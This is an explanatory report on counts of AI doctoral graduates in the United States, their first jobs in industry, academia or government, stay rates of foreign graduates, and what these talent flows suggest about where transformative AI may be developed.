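# Where AI doctoral graduates work and what talent flows imply for where advanced AI is developed

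## AI doctorates, research talent and the question of where advanced AI will appear

An AI doctorate is a PhD whose main research area is artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US agency that surveys new doctoral graduates, counts a degree as a research doctorate only if it requires an original intellectual contribution. In machine learning, this usually means a student finds an unanswered question, designs a method or experiment to answer it, tests it on actual models, and defends the result before experts.

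According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), the median doctoral graduate in computer and information sciences in 2023 finished seven years after starting graduate school, down from 7.8 years in 2018. Universities are therefore slow to meet demand for graduates. Extra students admitted in 2024 would begin to increase the number of graduates only around 2029 or 2030.

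In the last days of the Biden presidency, the Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists who advise the US president, published the *AI Talent Report* (2025). It treated skilled people as a critical input to AI and compared countries by how many of them each one trains, partly on grounds of national security. A year later, under President Trump, the council's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) likened AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised began to grow much faster than the rest. Forecasters use the term "transformative AI" for AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. If the first country to build it gains an advantage, any sign of which country that will be is worth watching.

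Where people with AI doctorates work is one hint about where advanced AI will be developed. Researchers devise the algorithms and run the training, and they are expensive. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29 to 49 percent of what laboratories spend on frontier models, those at or near the highest current capability. Companies rarely publish lists of their researchers, whereas universities report their degrees every year. But a doctorate is neither required for this work nor a guarantee of doing it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has hired researchers just out of high school. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes a star student at the University of Chicago who would be missing from a count of doctorates, having dropped out of the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

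### How many AI doctorates there are

Published figures for the yearly number of new AI doctorates in the United States range from a few hundred to six thousand. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), includes three of them: 442, about 6,030 and 2,874. The smallest comes from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computing departments what became of their graduates. Siek and Batten (2025) give the full breakdown in *Taulbee Survey 2024*. A federal survey asks the graduates themselves similar questions, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* gives another total.

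| Number | Year and place | Whom it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 2022, US | Doctorates that universities filed under the official degree code for AI | Council of Economic Advisers |
| 442 | 2024, US and Canada | AI and machine-learning doctorates with a known first job there in a company, a university or government | Stanford HAI |
| 515 | 2024, US | Doctorates in "artificial intelligence" (295) and "data mining and machine learning" (220) | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
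| 545 | 2024, US and Canada | All AI and machine-learning doctorates that responding departments reported | Siek and Batten |
| 2,874 | 2023, US | Doctorates in information and communication technology | Stanford HAI |
| Over 3,900 | 2023, US | Doctorates in computing, broadly defined | National Academies |
| About 6,030 | 2024, US | Doctorates in any "AI software-related" major | Stanford HAI |

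Of the 545 graduates, 82 went abroad or to places their departments did not know, which leaves 463. Companies hired 288 of those, universities 145 and government 9, a total of 442. The other 21 were self-employed, unemployed, or in categories that the AI Index leaves off its chart.

Even the count of 545 AI and machine learning graduates is too low. Only 157 of the 314 departments surveyed replied, and those that did gave no specialty for another 545 graduates (the match is a coincidence). The survey also counts 107 graduates in robotics and computer vision separately, though many of them would call their work AI. Among graduates with a known specialty, 30 percent were in AI or machine learning. If the same share holds among those without one listed, about 164 more belong in the count, for a rough total near 710. Doubling that to account for the departments that didn't reply gives 1,420,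 which is probably too high, since larger and more research-intensive departments may report more consistently, as the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* cautions. The response rate recovered to 62 percent in that later survey, but only because the association invited fewer departments, and the number that replied fell again, to 141.

The federal survey has a different weakness. More than 90 percent of new doctorates answer it, according to the National Academies, but it classifies them only by the name of their field. In 2024 the largest computing field by far was "computer science", with 1,772 graduates. Someone who wrote a thesis on language models could be in that group or among the 515. The survey also lists "data mining and machine learning" under interdisciplinary sciences, so the total of 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences excludes all 220 graduates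 in that field.

There is an official degree code for AI, but very few universities use it. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Computer and Information Sciences and Support Services* defines code 11.0102, "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", in terms of symbolic inference, the simulation of human reasoning and the design of robots, with no mention of neural networks. Stanford HAI dates the code to 2016, though the education agency had already marked it as new in the 2000 edition of its classification. Most universities file their students under the general computing code, 11.0101, probably because the code describes the programme a student enrols in rather than the thesis topic, and most machine learning students enrol in computer science.

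The Council of Economic Advisers tried to get round the problem by casting the net wide. Its staff went through the 2,320 fields in the federal classification and marked 154 as relevant to AI, 51 of them on the software side, and Stanford HAI took over this list for its figure of about 6,030. The Council itself rated 27 of the 51 as only indirectly relevant. Topology is on the list, as are linguistics and financial mathematics. A topologist may well be able to move into AI, and the list makes sense as a measure of people who could do the work. As a count of people whose doctorate is in AI, 6,030 is far too high. (The companion list for hardware adds about 9,550 doctorates, from fields as distant as polymer chemistry.)

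The figure of 2,874 is for comparing countries. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich states, and covers doctorates in computing, networks, microelectronics, software and multimedia. It therefore includes specialists in computer networks but excludes statisticians who work on machine learning. On this measure, the United Kingdom awarded 1,218 doctorates in 2023 and Germany 1,004.

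The OECD dataset omits China and India because it covers only member countries and several other states. Both countries also publish their degrees in groups as broad as "science" and "engineering", so nobody can separate computing degrees from the national totals. Using these broad groups, the Council of Economic Advisers found that China awarded 99 percent more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2022, up from 65 percent more in 2018. When the Council applied the same grouping to American data, about a third of the graduates were in fields with no bearing on AI. These statistics cannot show how many AI doctorates China awards, and comparing the 442 with a Chinese total for all of science and engineering would produce an enormous but meaningless gap.

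### Stocks, flows and staying

A yearly count of degrees is a flow, the number of people who enter or leave a group in a given period. The stock is the number of researchers in a place at one time. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + new graduates + arrivals from abroad − departures abroad + people switching into AI work − people leaving it

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the net flow of people with AI-relevant doctorates into the United States, meaning those who come after a foreign degree minus those who leave after an American one, is almost exactly zero. Net flow would be about zero whether nobody moved or thousands moved in each direction, and it doesn't measure whether the people who came were as good as the people who left.

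Switching between fields is easy to overlook because no university records it. The Council estimates that between 2015 and 2022, American job postings that asked for AI software skills grew by 31.7 percent a year, while doctorates in the matching fields grew by 2.9 percent a year. The number of postings can't be compared directly with the number of degrees, but such a large difference in growth suggests that employers found many of their people among holders of lower degrees, in neighbouring fields or abroad.

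Stay rates are easy to confuse with first destinations. A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates who still work in the country of their degree after a stated number of years. A first destination is the job a graduate takes directly after the degree. The latest figures from the Computing Research Association cover first destinations. Of the 2,093 people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024–25, 1,368 took a first job there, 104 took one elsewhere, and the departments did not know about the other 621. The share who stayed is 93 percent if the unknowns are excluded and 65 percent if all of them are assumed to have left. Neither figure is a stay rate, because both include American citizens and cover only first jobs.

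### What "where" can mean

A country can be said to develop an AI system because the company has its headquarters there, its staff work there, the data centres used to train the model are there, or the people who did the work come from there. All four may point to the same country for a small company in one city, but they do not for Google DeepMind.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, but a Californian company owns and funds it. Its researchers work in London, Paris, Zurich, California and elsewhere. Google trains the laboratory's Gemini models in its own data centres, which need not be near any of those offices. Legg took his first degree in New Zealand and his doctorate in Switzerland, and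 he works in Britain for this American-owned laboratory. Most studies of talent would count him as a New Zealander, because they take the country of the undergraduate degree as the country of origin.

Which meaning of "where" matters depends on the concern behind the question. A government has the most leverage over companies headquartered on its territory and over data centres it can inspect or cut off from power. Office locations matter more for immigration policy and for know-how, which moves when people change jobs. Researchers' origins show which countries supplied the talent and, less certainly, where some of it might return.

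Talent statistics often mix up where researchers work and where their employers are based, and the explanation is usually in a footnote. When the Council of Economic Advisers reported how many top researchers work in American and Chinese companies, it assigned each person to the country of the company's headquarters and noted that the person might work in another. Under that rule, a Chicago student who joins ByteDance counts toward China, even if they work in California. A DeepMind researcher in London counts toward Britain or the United States, depending on whether the person classifying the data uses the headquarters of the laboratory or of its parent company.

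### From graduates to the first transformative system

The argument for predicting the future leader in AI from doctorates has roughly five steps. First, a country's universities graduate many AI doctorates. Second, enough of these graduates join employers that do research on advanced models instead of going to hedge funds, where new doctorates can earn more than $1 million, according to Sternlicht. Third, those employers are in the same country, by whichever definition of location matters. Fourth, some of them are frontier laboratories, organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability. Fifth, the laboratory with the best researchers builds the first transformative system, ahead of rivals that have more money or more compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models.

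Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. The step from graduates to country looks weak in the American case, because 345 of the 515 people in the federal count for 2024, about two-thirds, held temporary visas. Whether they add to American capability depends on where they go next and whether the law lets them stay.

Inferring a country's research talent from its AI models, then using that talent to predict where models will be developed, is circular. China awards about twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States, yet most of the leading laboratories and most of the notable models were American when the Council of Economic Advisers wrote in 2025. The Council suggested that the American workforce might be more talented overall. That may be right, and the Council had some separate evidence for it, an estimate that American programmes had trained 1.9 times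 as many top conference authors as Chinese ones. But the lead in models would look the same if the researchers were equally good and American companies had more chips and capital.

Timing also weakens the link. At the median pace, a student who began graduate school in 2026 will finish in about 2033. If transformative AI arrives before then, that student's doctorate will have played no part in it, and the relevant researchers will be those already in the field and those who can move or switch fields in time. People may also not recognise the first such system when it appears, because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which may take years to show.

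## Whether new AI doctorates go to companies, universities or government

The first jobs of new AI doctoral graduates are an early sign of who will use their skills. The main evidence on these jobs in the United States and Canada is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974.

### How the Taulbee Survey counts first jobs

Each autumn the Computing Research Association sends a questionnaire to departments that award doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. For the 2025 survey, each department named a "data liaison", who forwarded each section to a colleague. The department, rather than the graduates themselves, reports how many doctorates it awarded in the previous academic year, the graduates' specialties and what kind of job each one took. The method relies on departments keeping track of graduates after they leave,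 which they often fail to do.

A separate figure for AI exists only because the association published a table of job types by specialty until 2024. In Siek and Batten's version, 288 AI doctorates joined companies in the United States or Canada. Of these, 213 took research jobs, 59 took non-research jobs, 2 became postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate) and 14 had company jobs of an unknown type. The table does not name employers, so a researcher at OpenAI and a researcher at an insurance company fall into the same category.

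AI doctoral graduates take company jobs more often than other computing doctoral graduates. Among 2024 graduates who stayed in the two countries, 62 percent of those in AI took a company job, compared with 51 percent of those in all other areas of computing.

### From an even split to a majority in companies

Stanford HAI has compiled the survey's AI figures into a series starting in 2010. The last column below gives industry's share of the total for the three sectors shown.

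| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 66% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Companies hired almost the same number of new AI doctorates in 2015 as in 2010, but their share rose because universities hired 30 fewer. The number going to companies then more than tripled by 2022. Since then it has barely changed, while the number going to universities has nearly doubled.

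The share of new AI doctoral graduates who went to companies in 2024 depends on which graduates are counted. Of the 442 who went to companies, universities or government, 288 went to companies, or 65 percent. Including another 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation lowers the share to 62.75 percent (288 of 459). Both calculations leave out four people whose status was unknown to their departments. Stanford HAI gives 65 percent in its text and 62.75 percent on its chart. Its peak of 77 percent for 2022 (280 of 362) counts only graduates who went to companies, universities or government, so it should be compared with 65 percent. Comparing it with 62.75 percent would exaggerate the fall by more than two percentage points.

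The number of graduates entering companies has been nearly flat since 2022, but industry's share has fallen by 12 points. Stanford HAI's own summary of the series wrongly says that the share "has stayed flat", although the same chapter reports the fall a few pages later. The summary also says that "all of the growth has gone to academia", but of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, 8 to companies and 6 to government. The number entering academia nearly doubled, but academia's share, which the chapter describes as "nearly doubling", rose by about half, from 22 to 33 percent.

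Changing the denominator cannot correct for changes in which departments respond. The survey had responses from 182 departments in 2022 but only 157 in 2024. The 22 percent growth in AI doctorates therefore came from fewer departments, and growth per responding department was about 42 percent. If the departments that dropped out usually sent many graduates to companies, their absence alone would raise the academic share.

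First jobs in academia are also often temporary. Of the 145 graduates who went to universities in 2024, 62 were postdocs and 21 held other research posts. Only 38 had tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Some of the postdocs will join companies when their contracts end, but the Taulbee series will not show these moves because it records only first jobs.

### The graduates whose jobs nobody reported

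In the Computing Research Association's latest survey, for the academic year 2024–25, American departments reported 2,093 new doctorates across all computing fields, including AI. Of the 1,515 graduates whose outcomes the departments knew, 935 (61.7 percent) went to industry, 488 to academia and 44 to government. Another 37 were self-employed or in other situations, and 11 were unemployed. The departments had no information on the remaining 578.

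The figure of 61.7 percent applies to the whole class only if those 578 people made similar choices to the rest. If none of them joined a company, the true share is 45 percent (935 of 2,093). If all of them did, it is 72 percent (1,513 of 2,093). Neither extreme is likely. Industry's share would be below half only if fewer than one in five of the missing graduates joined a company, compared with about three in five of the others. It is fairly safe to say that most new computing doctorates from these departments went to companies, but the exact percentage is much less certain. These bounds apply only to departments that answered the survey.

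The same calculation for AI in 2024 gives a much narrower range. Of 545 AI doctoral graduates, 308 joined companies worldwide and 48 had unknown outcomes, so the share that joined companies must lie between 57 and 65 percent. This range is less precise than it looks, because departments also did not know the jobs of 406 graduates with no listed specialty. Many of the AI graduates whom departments lost track of are probably in that group, and so are missing from the AI figures.

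To separate real changes from changes in which departments reply, the association now follows 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Among their American graduates with known outcomes, industry's share was 63.1 percent in 2022, 60.0 percent in 2023, 54.8 percent in 2024 and 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share reached 40.1 percent in 2024 and fell to 33.1 percent in 2025. So the shift toward universities was real, at least in these departments, but most of it reversed within a year.

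The published tables do not show whether AI graduates followed the same path in 2025, because the Computing Research Association's redesigned report split the old table into separate ones for specialties and jobs. In 2024, the industry share among AI doctorates with known outcomes was about 8 percentage points higher than among computing doctorates as a whole. If that gap persisted, the AI share in 2025 would be about 70 percent, but this is a guess based on one year's gap.

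The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) gets around the departments by asking graduates about their plans. In NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, 63.0 percent of the 2024 graduates with definite jobs were going to industry, 30.3 percent to academia and 2.4 percent to government. This looks like close agreement with the Taulbee Survey, but NCSES leaves postdocs out of these percentages. Of the 2,256 graduates who described their plans, 56.5 percent had a definite job, 19.6 percent had a definite postdoc and 22.0 percent were still looking. With the postdocs included, companies took only about 47 percent of the people with definite plans. The Taulbee Survey, which counts most postdocs as academics, had 54 percent going to North American companies that year. Some of the difference may come from graduates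 who were still looking when they answered NCSES and later found company jobs. (In NCSES's *Definite non-postdoc employment commitments in industry or business in the United States*, a definite job means a signed contract, a similar commitment or a return to an earlier employer, and self-employed people count as industry.)

The federal answers support the swing toward universities between 2022 and 2024. According to NCSES, 18.1 percent of men with definite jobs were going to academia in 2022. The 2024 figure of 30.3 percent covers both sexes, so the two are not directly comparable. But men earn about three-quarters of computing doctorates, so the overall academic share could have been as high in 2022 only if about two-thirds of the women had chosen academia, which is implausible.

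### What happens after the first job

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers through American payroll records from 2001 to 2021. They took authors and their institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications. For each author, they searched Census Bureau records for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution, then checked which of them had been on its payroll within two years of the paper. This matched 63 percent of the author–paper pairs. Because the payroll data come from state unemployment insurance, the team could keep following people who had stopped publishing, which studies based only on papers cannot do.

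The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. That is close to the Taulbee figure for AI graduates, but it covers people at every stage of their careers, while the Taulbee Survey counts each year's new graduates. The 2019 figure also includes anyone who published mainly in AI or a neighbouring field such as mathematical optimisation, with or without a doctorate. "Industry" here means every employer other than colleges, universities and similar schools, so it includes hospitals.

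Pay is the most obvious reason to leave universities for industry. The pay needed to be in the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, and would be larger if the records included unexercised stock options. Average pay for academic AI researchers fell by 22 percent after inflation, which Akcigit and colleagues attribute partly to the growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in their sample. The data stop before the hiring race that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the current gap may be very different.

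As the gap widened, the share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2 percent in about 2010 to 3.4 percent in the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of the people who moved stayed in industry over the next five years. Some of these moves are new graduates taking their first company job, because a doctoral student who has published a paper and earns a wage as a teaching assistant can count as an academic researcher.

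After 2017, more academics moved to "incumbents", companies more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moving to an incumbent rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Older academics moved more often to both kinds of employer. Akcigit and colleagues connect the younger group's shift to incumbents with the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, which favored companies that had large amounts of data and compute. The age cutoff may also explain part of the shift, since Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. Meta, founded in 2004, was too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the study.

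To see how a move changes someone's work, the study compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same field, age and year who changed universities, since both groups were willing to move. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything. They received about six times as many patents, though from a low base, and earned 63 percent more. For scientists in general, the same kind of move raised pay by 23 percent. The comparison can't rule out that people who had already lost interest in publishing were more likely to choose companies, but this is less of a worry because the two groups had followed similar paths before they moved.

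Evidence from outside North America is much thinner. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 authors worldwide from 89 computer science conferences with their career profiles on a large professional network. Among those with doctorates, the share working in industry three years after graduation rose from 39 percent for the class of 2005 to 53 percent for the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26 to 15 percent, while the share at six large American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent. About a fifth of the 2020 graduates in industry were therefore at one of these six companies, which do not include newer laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

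The worldwide sample leans toward the United States, where 45 percent of the authors had lived or worked. China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and Canada each supplied between 3 and 6 percent, far too little in China's case to represent its researchers. The study does not give a separate industry share for any of these countries. Taulbee figures for Canada show that 46 of the 74 graduates with known outcomes in 2025 went to industry, nearly the same share as in the United States, but departments did not know where another 66 had gone. Siek and Batten's table also includes 24 AI doctoral graduates who left North America in 2024. Thirteen of them went to universities and nine to companies, whereas those who stayed more often went to companies. The group that left is tiny and includes only graduates of American and Canadian universities, and graduates of European or Chinese universities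 may make quite different choices.

### The dispute over a brain drain

People who speak of an academic "brain drain" in AI mean that companies are taking so many researchers that universities can no longer do their own work properly. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that the outflow threatens curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of the companies' products. Stanford HAI, by contrast, argues that the rise in academic first jobs since 2022 "challenges the narrative" of an exodus.

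The two sides mostly describe different people in different years. The payroll data end in 2021, just before the academic rebound began, so the rebound doesn't contradict what Akcigit and colleagues found. Stanford HAI's figures cover only new graduates, while much of the worry is about established professors. A university that loses a well-known professor and hires two postdocs gains a researcher overall but may have nobody left who can supervise a doctorate.

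In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities went on to found fewer AI companies and raise less money for them. The effect was significant for the loss of tenured professors and of professors at top universities. Gofman and Jin's preferred explanation is that students learned less about AI after the professors left. This is good evidence that such departures harm the creation and funding of AI start-ups, but Gofman and Jin did not test whether the students became worse researchers, which matters more for predicting who will build advanced AI.

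There is also some evidence that companies draw away the strongest young researchers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the shift from tenure-track jobs to the six large companies was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments. They also studied first-time submitters to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected submissions public. Among those who did not already work at one of the six, they compared authors whose papers were accepted with rejected authors who had similar referee scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. Because the two groups were so similar, the likely explanation is that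 the companies use publications to identify talent early.

Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in industry for 2001–2010 and 18,000 for 2011–2021. Together with the industry shares they report, these counts imply that the number in universities also grew, but more slowly. The word "drain" is therefore misleading in suggesting that universities are emptying. Many academics also work for companies. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job was 9.9 percent before 2017 and 11.5 percent from 2017 to 2021. The true figure is higher, since the payroll data leave out most consulting.

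The loss to public research is also uneven. Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers in Miserocchi and colleagues' sample published 46 percent fewer AI papers, and 65 percent fewer in other areas of computing, than the team would have expected from people who took tenure-track jobs. Yet they became relatively more likely to write one of the most-cited AI papers. Because company researchers publish less, measures of talent based on papers are also more likely to miss them.

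Weak corporate hiring is the simplest explanation for why universities gained ground between 2022 and 2024. The number of AI doctorates grew by 22 percent while companies kept hiring about 280 a year, so the extra graduates had to go elsewhere. The Boston Consulting Group's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) attributes a decline in the flow of tech talent into the United States largely to falling hiring rates in the American technology sector and less movement of talent worldwide. It says the decline began more than two years before recent changes in US policy, which fits the timing. Starting salaries offer weaker evidence. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* describes a survey of American employers in which projected pay for new computer science doctorates fell by 9.2 percent in 2025 and by a smaller amount in 2026. But industry's share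 of computing graduates recovered in 2025, so falling pay offers did not keep people in universities.

A brain drain from universities to companies matters less than the name suggests for predicting which country will build advanced AI first. A professor who leaves Stanford for Google usually remains in the American workforce and gains access to far more compute. If the move leaves fewer people to train the next group of doctoral students, it would harm the country, but only after some years, because a doctorate takes years to complete.

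## Which countries AI doctorates work in after graduating

Most new AI doctoral graduates in the United States hold temporary visas, so the country depends heavily on people who might leave to work abroad. Most foreign graduates have stayed so far, but estimates of the share range from 64 percent to about 90 percent. Much of the spread comes from counting different people at different points in their careers.

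### Plans, first jobs and later addresses

The earliest measure comes from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an NCSES questionnaire that asks students near graduation about their plans. NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* lists 1,498 people on temporary visas who earned doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Of these, 1,063 had a definite job or postdoc, and 953 of those positions were in the United States. Those staying were therefore 90 percent of the people with definite positions, but 64 percent of the whole group. Many of the 435 without definite positions probably found American jobs later.

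The survey also asks where graduates intend to live, whether or not they have a job. In NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026), 81 percent of computing graduates in 2020–23 planned to stay in the United States, compared with 82 percent in 2012–15. Both figures are probably slightly low because NCSES includes people who skipped the question in the total.

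In the Computing Research Association's 2025 Taulbee Survey, departments reported that 92.9 percent of the 1,472 American computing doctoral graduates whose location was known took first jobs in the United States. Of the 104 who left, 23 went to China, 20 to the European Union, 12 to Canada, 4 to India and 45 to other countries. American citizens rarely leave, which raises the share who stayed. About 64 percent of graduates whose residency the departments knew were nonresidents. If the same share applies to the 1,472 graduates, and all 104 who left were foreigners, about 89 percent of the foreigners stayed, close to the 90 percent in the federal survey.

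NCSES also contacts a sample of graduates years later and asks where they live. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (NCSES, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the 2017–19 graduates in computer and mathematical sciences still lived in the United States in early 2023, compared with 76 percent of the 2012–14 graduates in the same fields. These are two different groups of people, and some who leave come back, so the similar rates do not mean that nobody leaves between the fifth year and the tenth.

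In these fields, graduates' plans are a fair guide to whether they stay. About 79 percent of 2016–19 graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics planned to stay in the country, four points more than the share of 2017–19 graduates who were there in 2023. Plans are much less reliable for some nationalities. The table covers all science and engineering fields.

| Citizenship | Planned to stay (2016–19 graduates) | Lived in the US in 2023 (2017–19 graduates) |
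|---|---|---|
| Iran | 92% | 97% |
| India | 88% | 86% |
| China | 82% | 83% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 68% |
| South Korea | 68% | 50% |
| Canada | 65% | 59% |
| Turkey | 65% | 53% |

Chinese and Indian graduates followed their plans almost exactly, while many South Koreans who had planned to stay in the United States left within about five years. The nationalities that American politicians worry most about losing are among the most likely to stay. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) puts the average stay rate at 73 percent for all countries and 68 percent for Europe excluding Turkey.

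### Graduates whom nobody can find

The Taulbee figure leaves out the 621 graduates whom departments could not locate. Some of them certainly work in the United States, but departments probably lose track of graduates more easily when they leave the country. A graduate who goes home may lose the American phone number, the profile on an English-language networking site and the contact with a former supervisor that one who joins a company in Seattle would probably keep.

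Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, had trouble reaching graduates in China when they surveyed AI doctorates for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They listed nearly 3,500 people who had written AI dissertations at leading American universities, and found email addresses for 2,325. Graduates working in China made up 17 percent of the people without a usable address, but only 1 percent of those with one. If these percentages hold for everyone on the list, the team had addresses for about 23 graduates in China and none for about 200. That means roughly nine in ten graduates in China had no usable address, compared with a third of the whole list.

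Departments know their own graduates better than outsiders do, so the bias in the Taulbee Survey should be milder. If departments were twice as likely to lose track of graduates who left the country as of those who stayed, the known numbers would imply that 89 percent of the 2,093 graduates stayed. If they were three times as likely, the figure would be about 85 percent. Accounting for missing graduates could therefore lower the stay rate by several points, but the bias would have to be extreme for even a third of graduates to have left.

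The federal follow-up survey has a similar weakness. It samples only about a tenth of past graduates, and about 65 percent of those reply, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that the National Science Foundation has advised against using some editions to study migration because so many graduates abroad did not respond.

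### Following AI graduates through their careers

Most of these figures cover all of computing, or computing and mathematics together. The usual baseline for AI doctorates alone is CSET's work, which is now several years old. Aiken and colleagues received 254 replies around the end of 2019, an 11 percent response rate. Of the respondents, 83 percent worked in the United States, but most were American citizens. Among noncitizens, about 70 percent (76 of roughly 108) worked there. Academics were also overrepresented, making up 54 percent of respondents against 34 percent in CSET's data on careers, and they may be readier than company researchers to take a post abroad.

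Of the 43 respondents who had left, 60 percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to the decision, 57 percent said the same of family obligations, and 33 percent said so of the American immigration system. Looser immigration rules might have kept some of this last group, but would have done little to keep someone who went home to look after a parent. CSET also found in the same survey that salary and immigration concerns influenced international graduates' job choices more often than citizens'.

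For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates instead of surveying them. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Stay rates were above 90 percent for people from Taiwan, India, Iran and China and about 75 percent for Europeans, with no sign of a decline. Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, which discusses the study, reports that in every year from 2005 to 2018 only about 10 percent of Chinese computer science doctoral graduates planned to leave the United States.

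To see where graduates worked later in their careers, Shvadron and colleagues trained a model to match people with their later papers. They applied it to about 800,000 people who earned American science and engineering doctorates from 1980 to 2019. They counted someone as having left the United States if papers with a foreign affiliation outnumbered those with an American one for two years in a row. When they checked this rule against career histories that researchers had entered in a public registry, about 85 percent of the moves it identified were real, and it identified about 80 percent of all real moves.

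On this measure, 10 percent of all graduates had left after five years, 20 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. For people with AI-related dissertations, the fifteen-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent. These shares include American citizens, so they understate the share of foreigners who leave. Across all fields, the share of graduates who had left was about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates after five years and about half of it after fifteen. If nearly all the leavers were foreigners, three in four foreign graduates remained after five years, which agrees with NCSES, but only about half remained after fifteen. A five-year stay rate may therefore be a poor guide to where someone will spend a whole career. The study covers only people with at least five papers, so it misses many who went to companies and stopped publishing.

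| Time after the degree | People covered | Share in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At graduation, 2024 | Computing graduates on temporary visas with definite positions | 90% | NCSES |
| First job, 2025 | All computing graduates with known locations | 93% | Computing Research Association |
| First job, 2010s | International AI graduates | About 90% | CSET |
| 5 years, 2010s | International AI graduates | Over 80% | CSET |
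| About 5 years | Computing and mathematics graduates on temporary visas | 75% | NCSES |
| About 10 years | Computing and mathematics graduates on temporary visas | 76% | NCSES |
| 15 years | AI graduates of any nationality with at least five papers | 70–80% | Shvadron and colleagues |

The sources give similar estimates of the share of graduates who go to China among those who leave. In the Taulbee Survey, it was 23 of 104, or 22 percent. CSET put it below 20 percent for AI doctorates, and it was about 20 percent across all fields, based on Shvadron and colleagues' figures for 2015–19 graduates. If graduates who go to China are harder to trace than those who go to Canada or Germany, the first two figures are too low.

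### Chinese researchers six years later

Relations between the United States and China have worsened since CSET collected its data. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, examines whether Chinese researchers left as a result. It covers 100 people with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at a leading AI conference that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were still doctoral students or postdocs.

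Because the group has only 100 people, chance could considerably affect the share who stayed. If they were a random sample of similar researchers, the true share would probably lie between about 79 and 92 percent. A loss of 2.3 percent a year would leave 87 percent after six years (0.977⁶ ≈ 0.87) and half after 30 years. The ends of the 79 to 92 percent range correspond to yearly losses of about 3.9 and 1.3 percent, and even the higher rate does not look like a mass departure.

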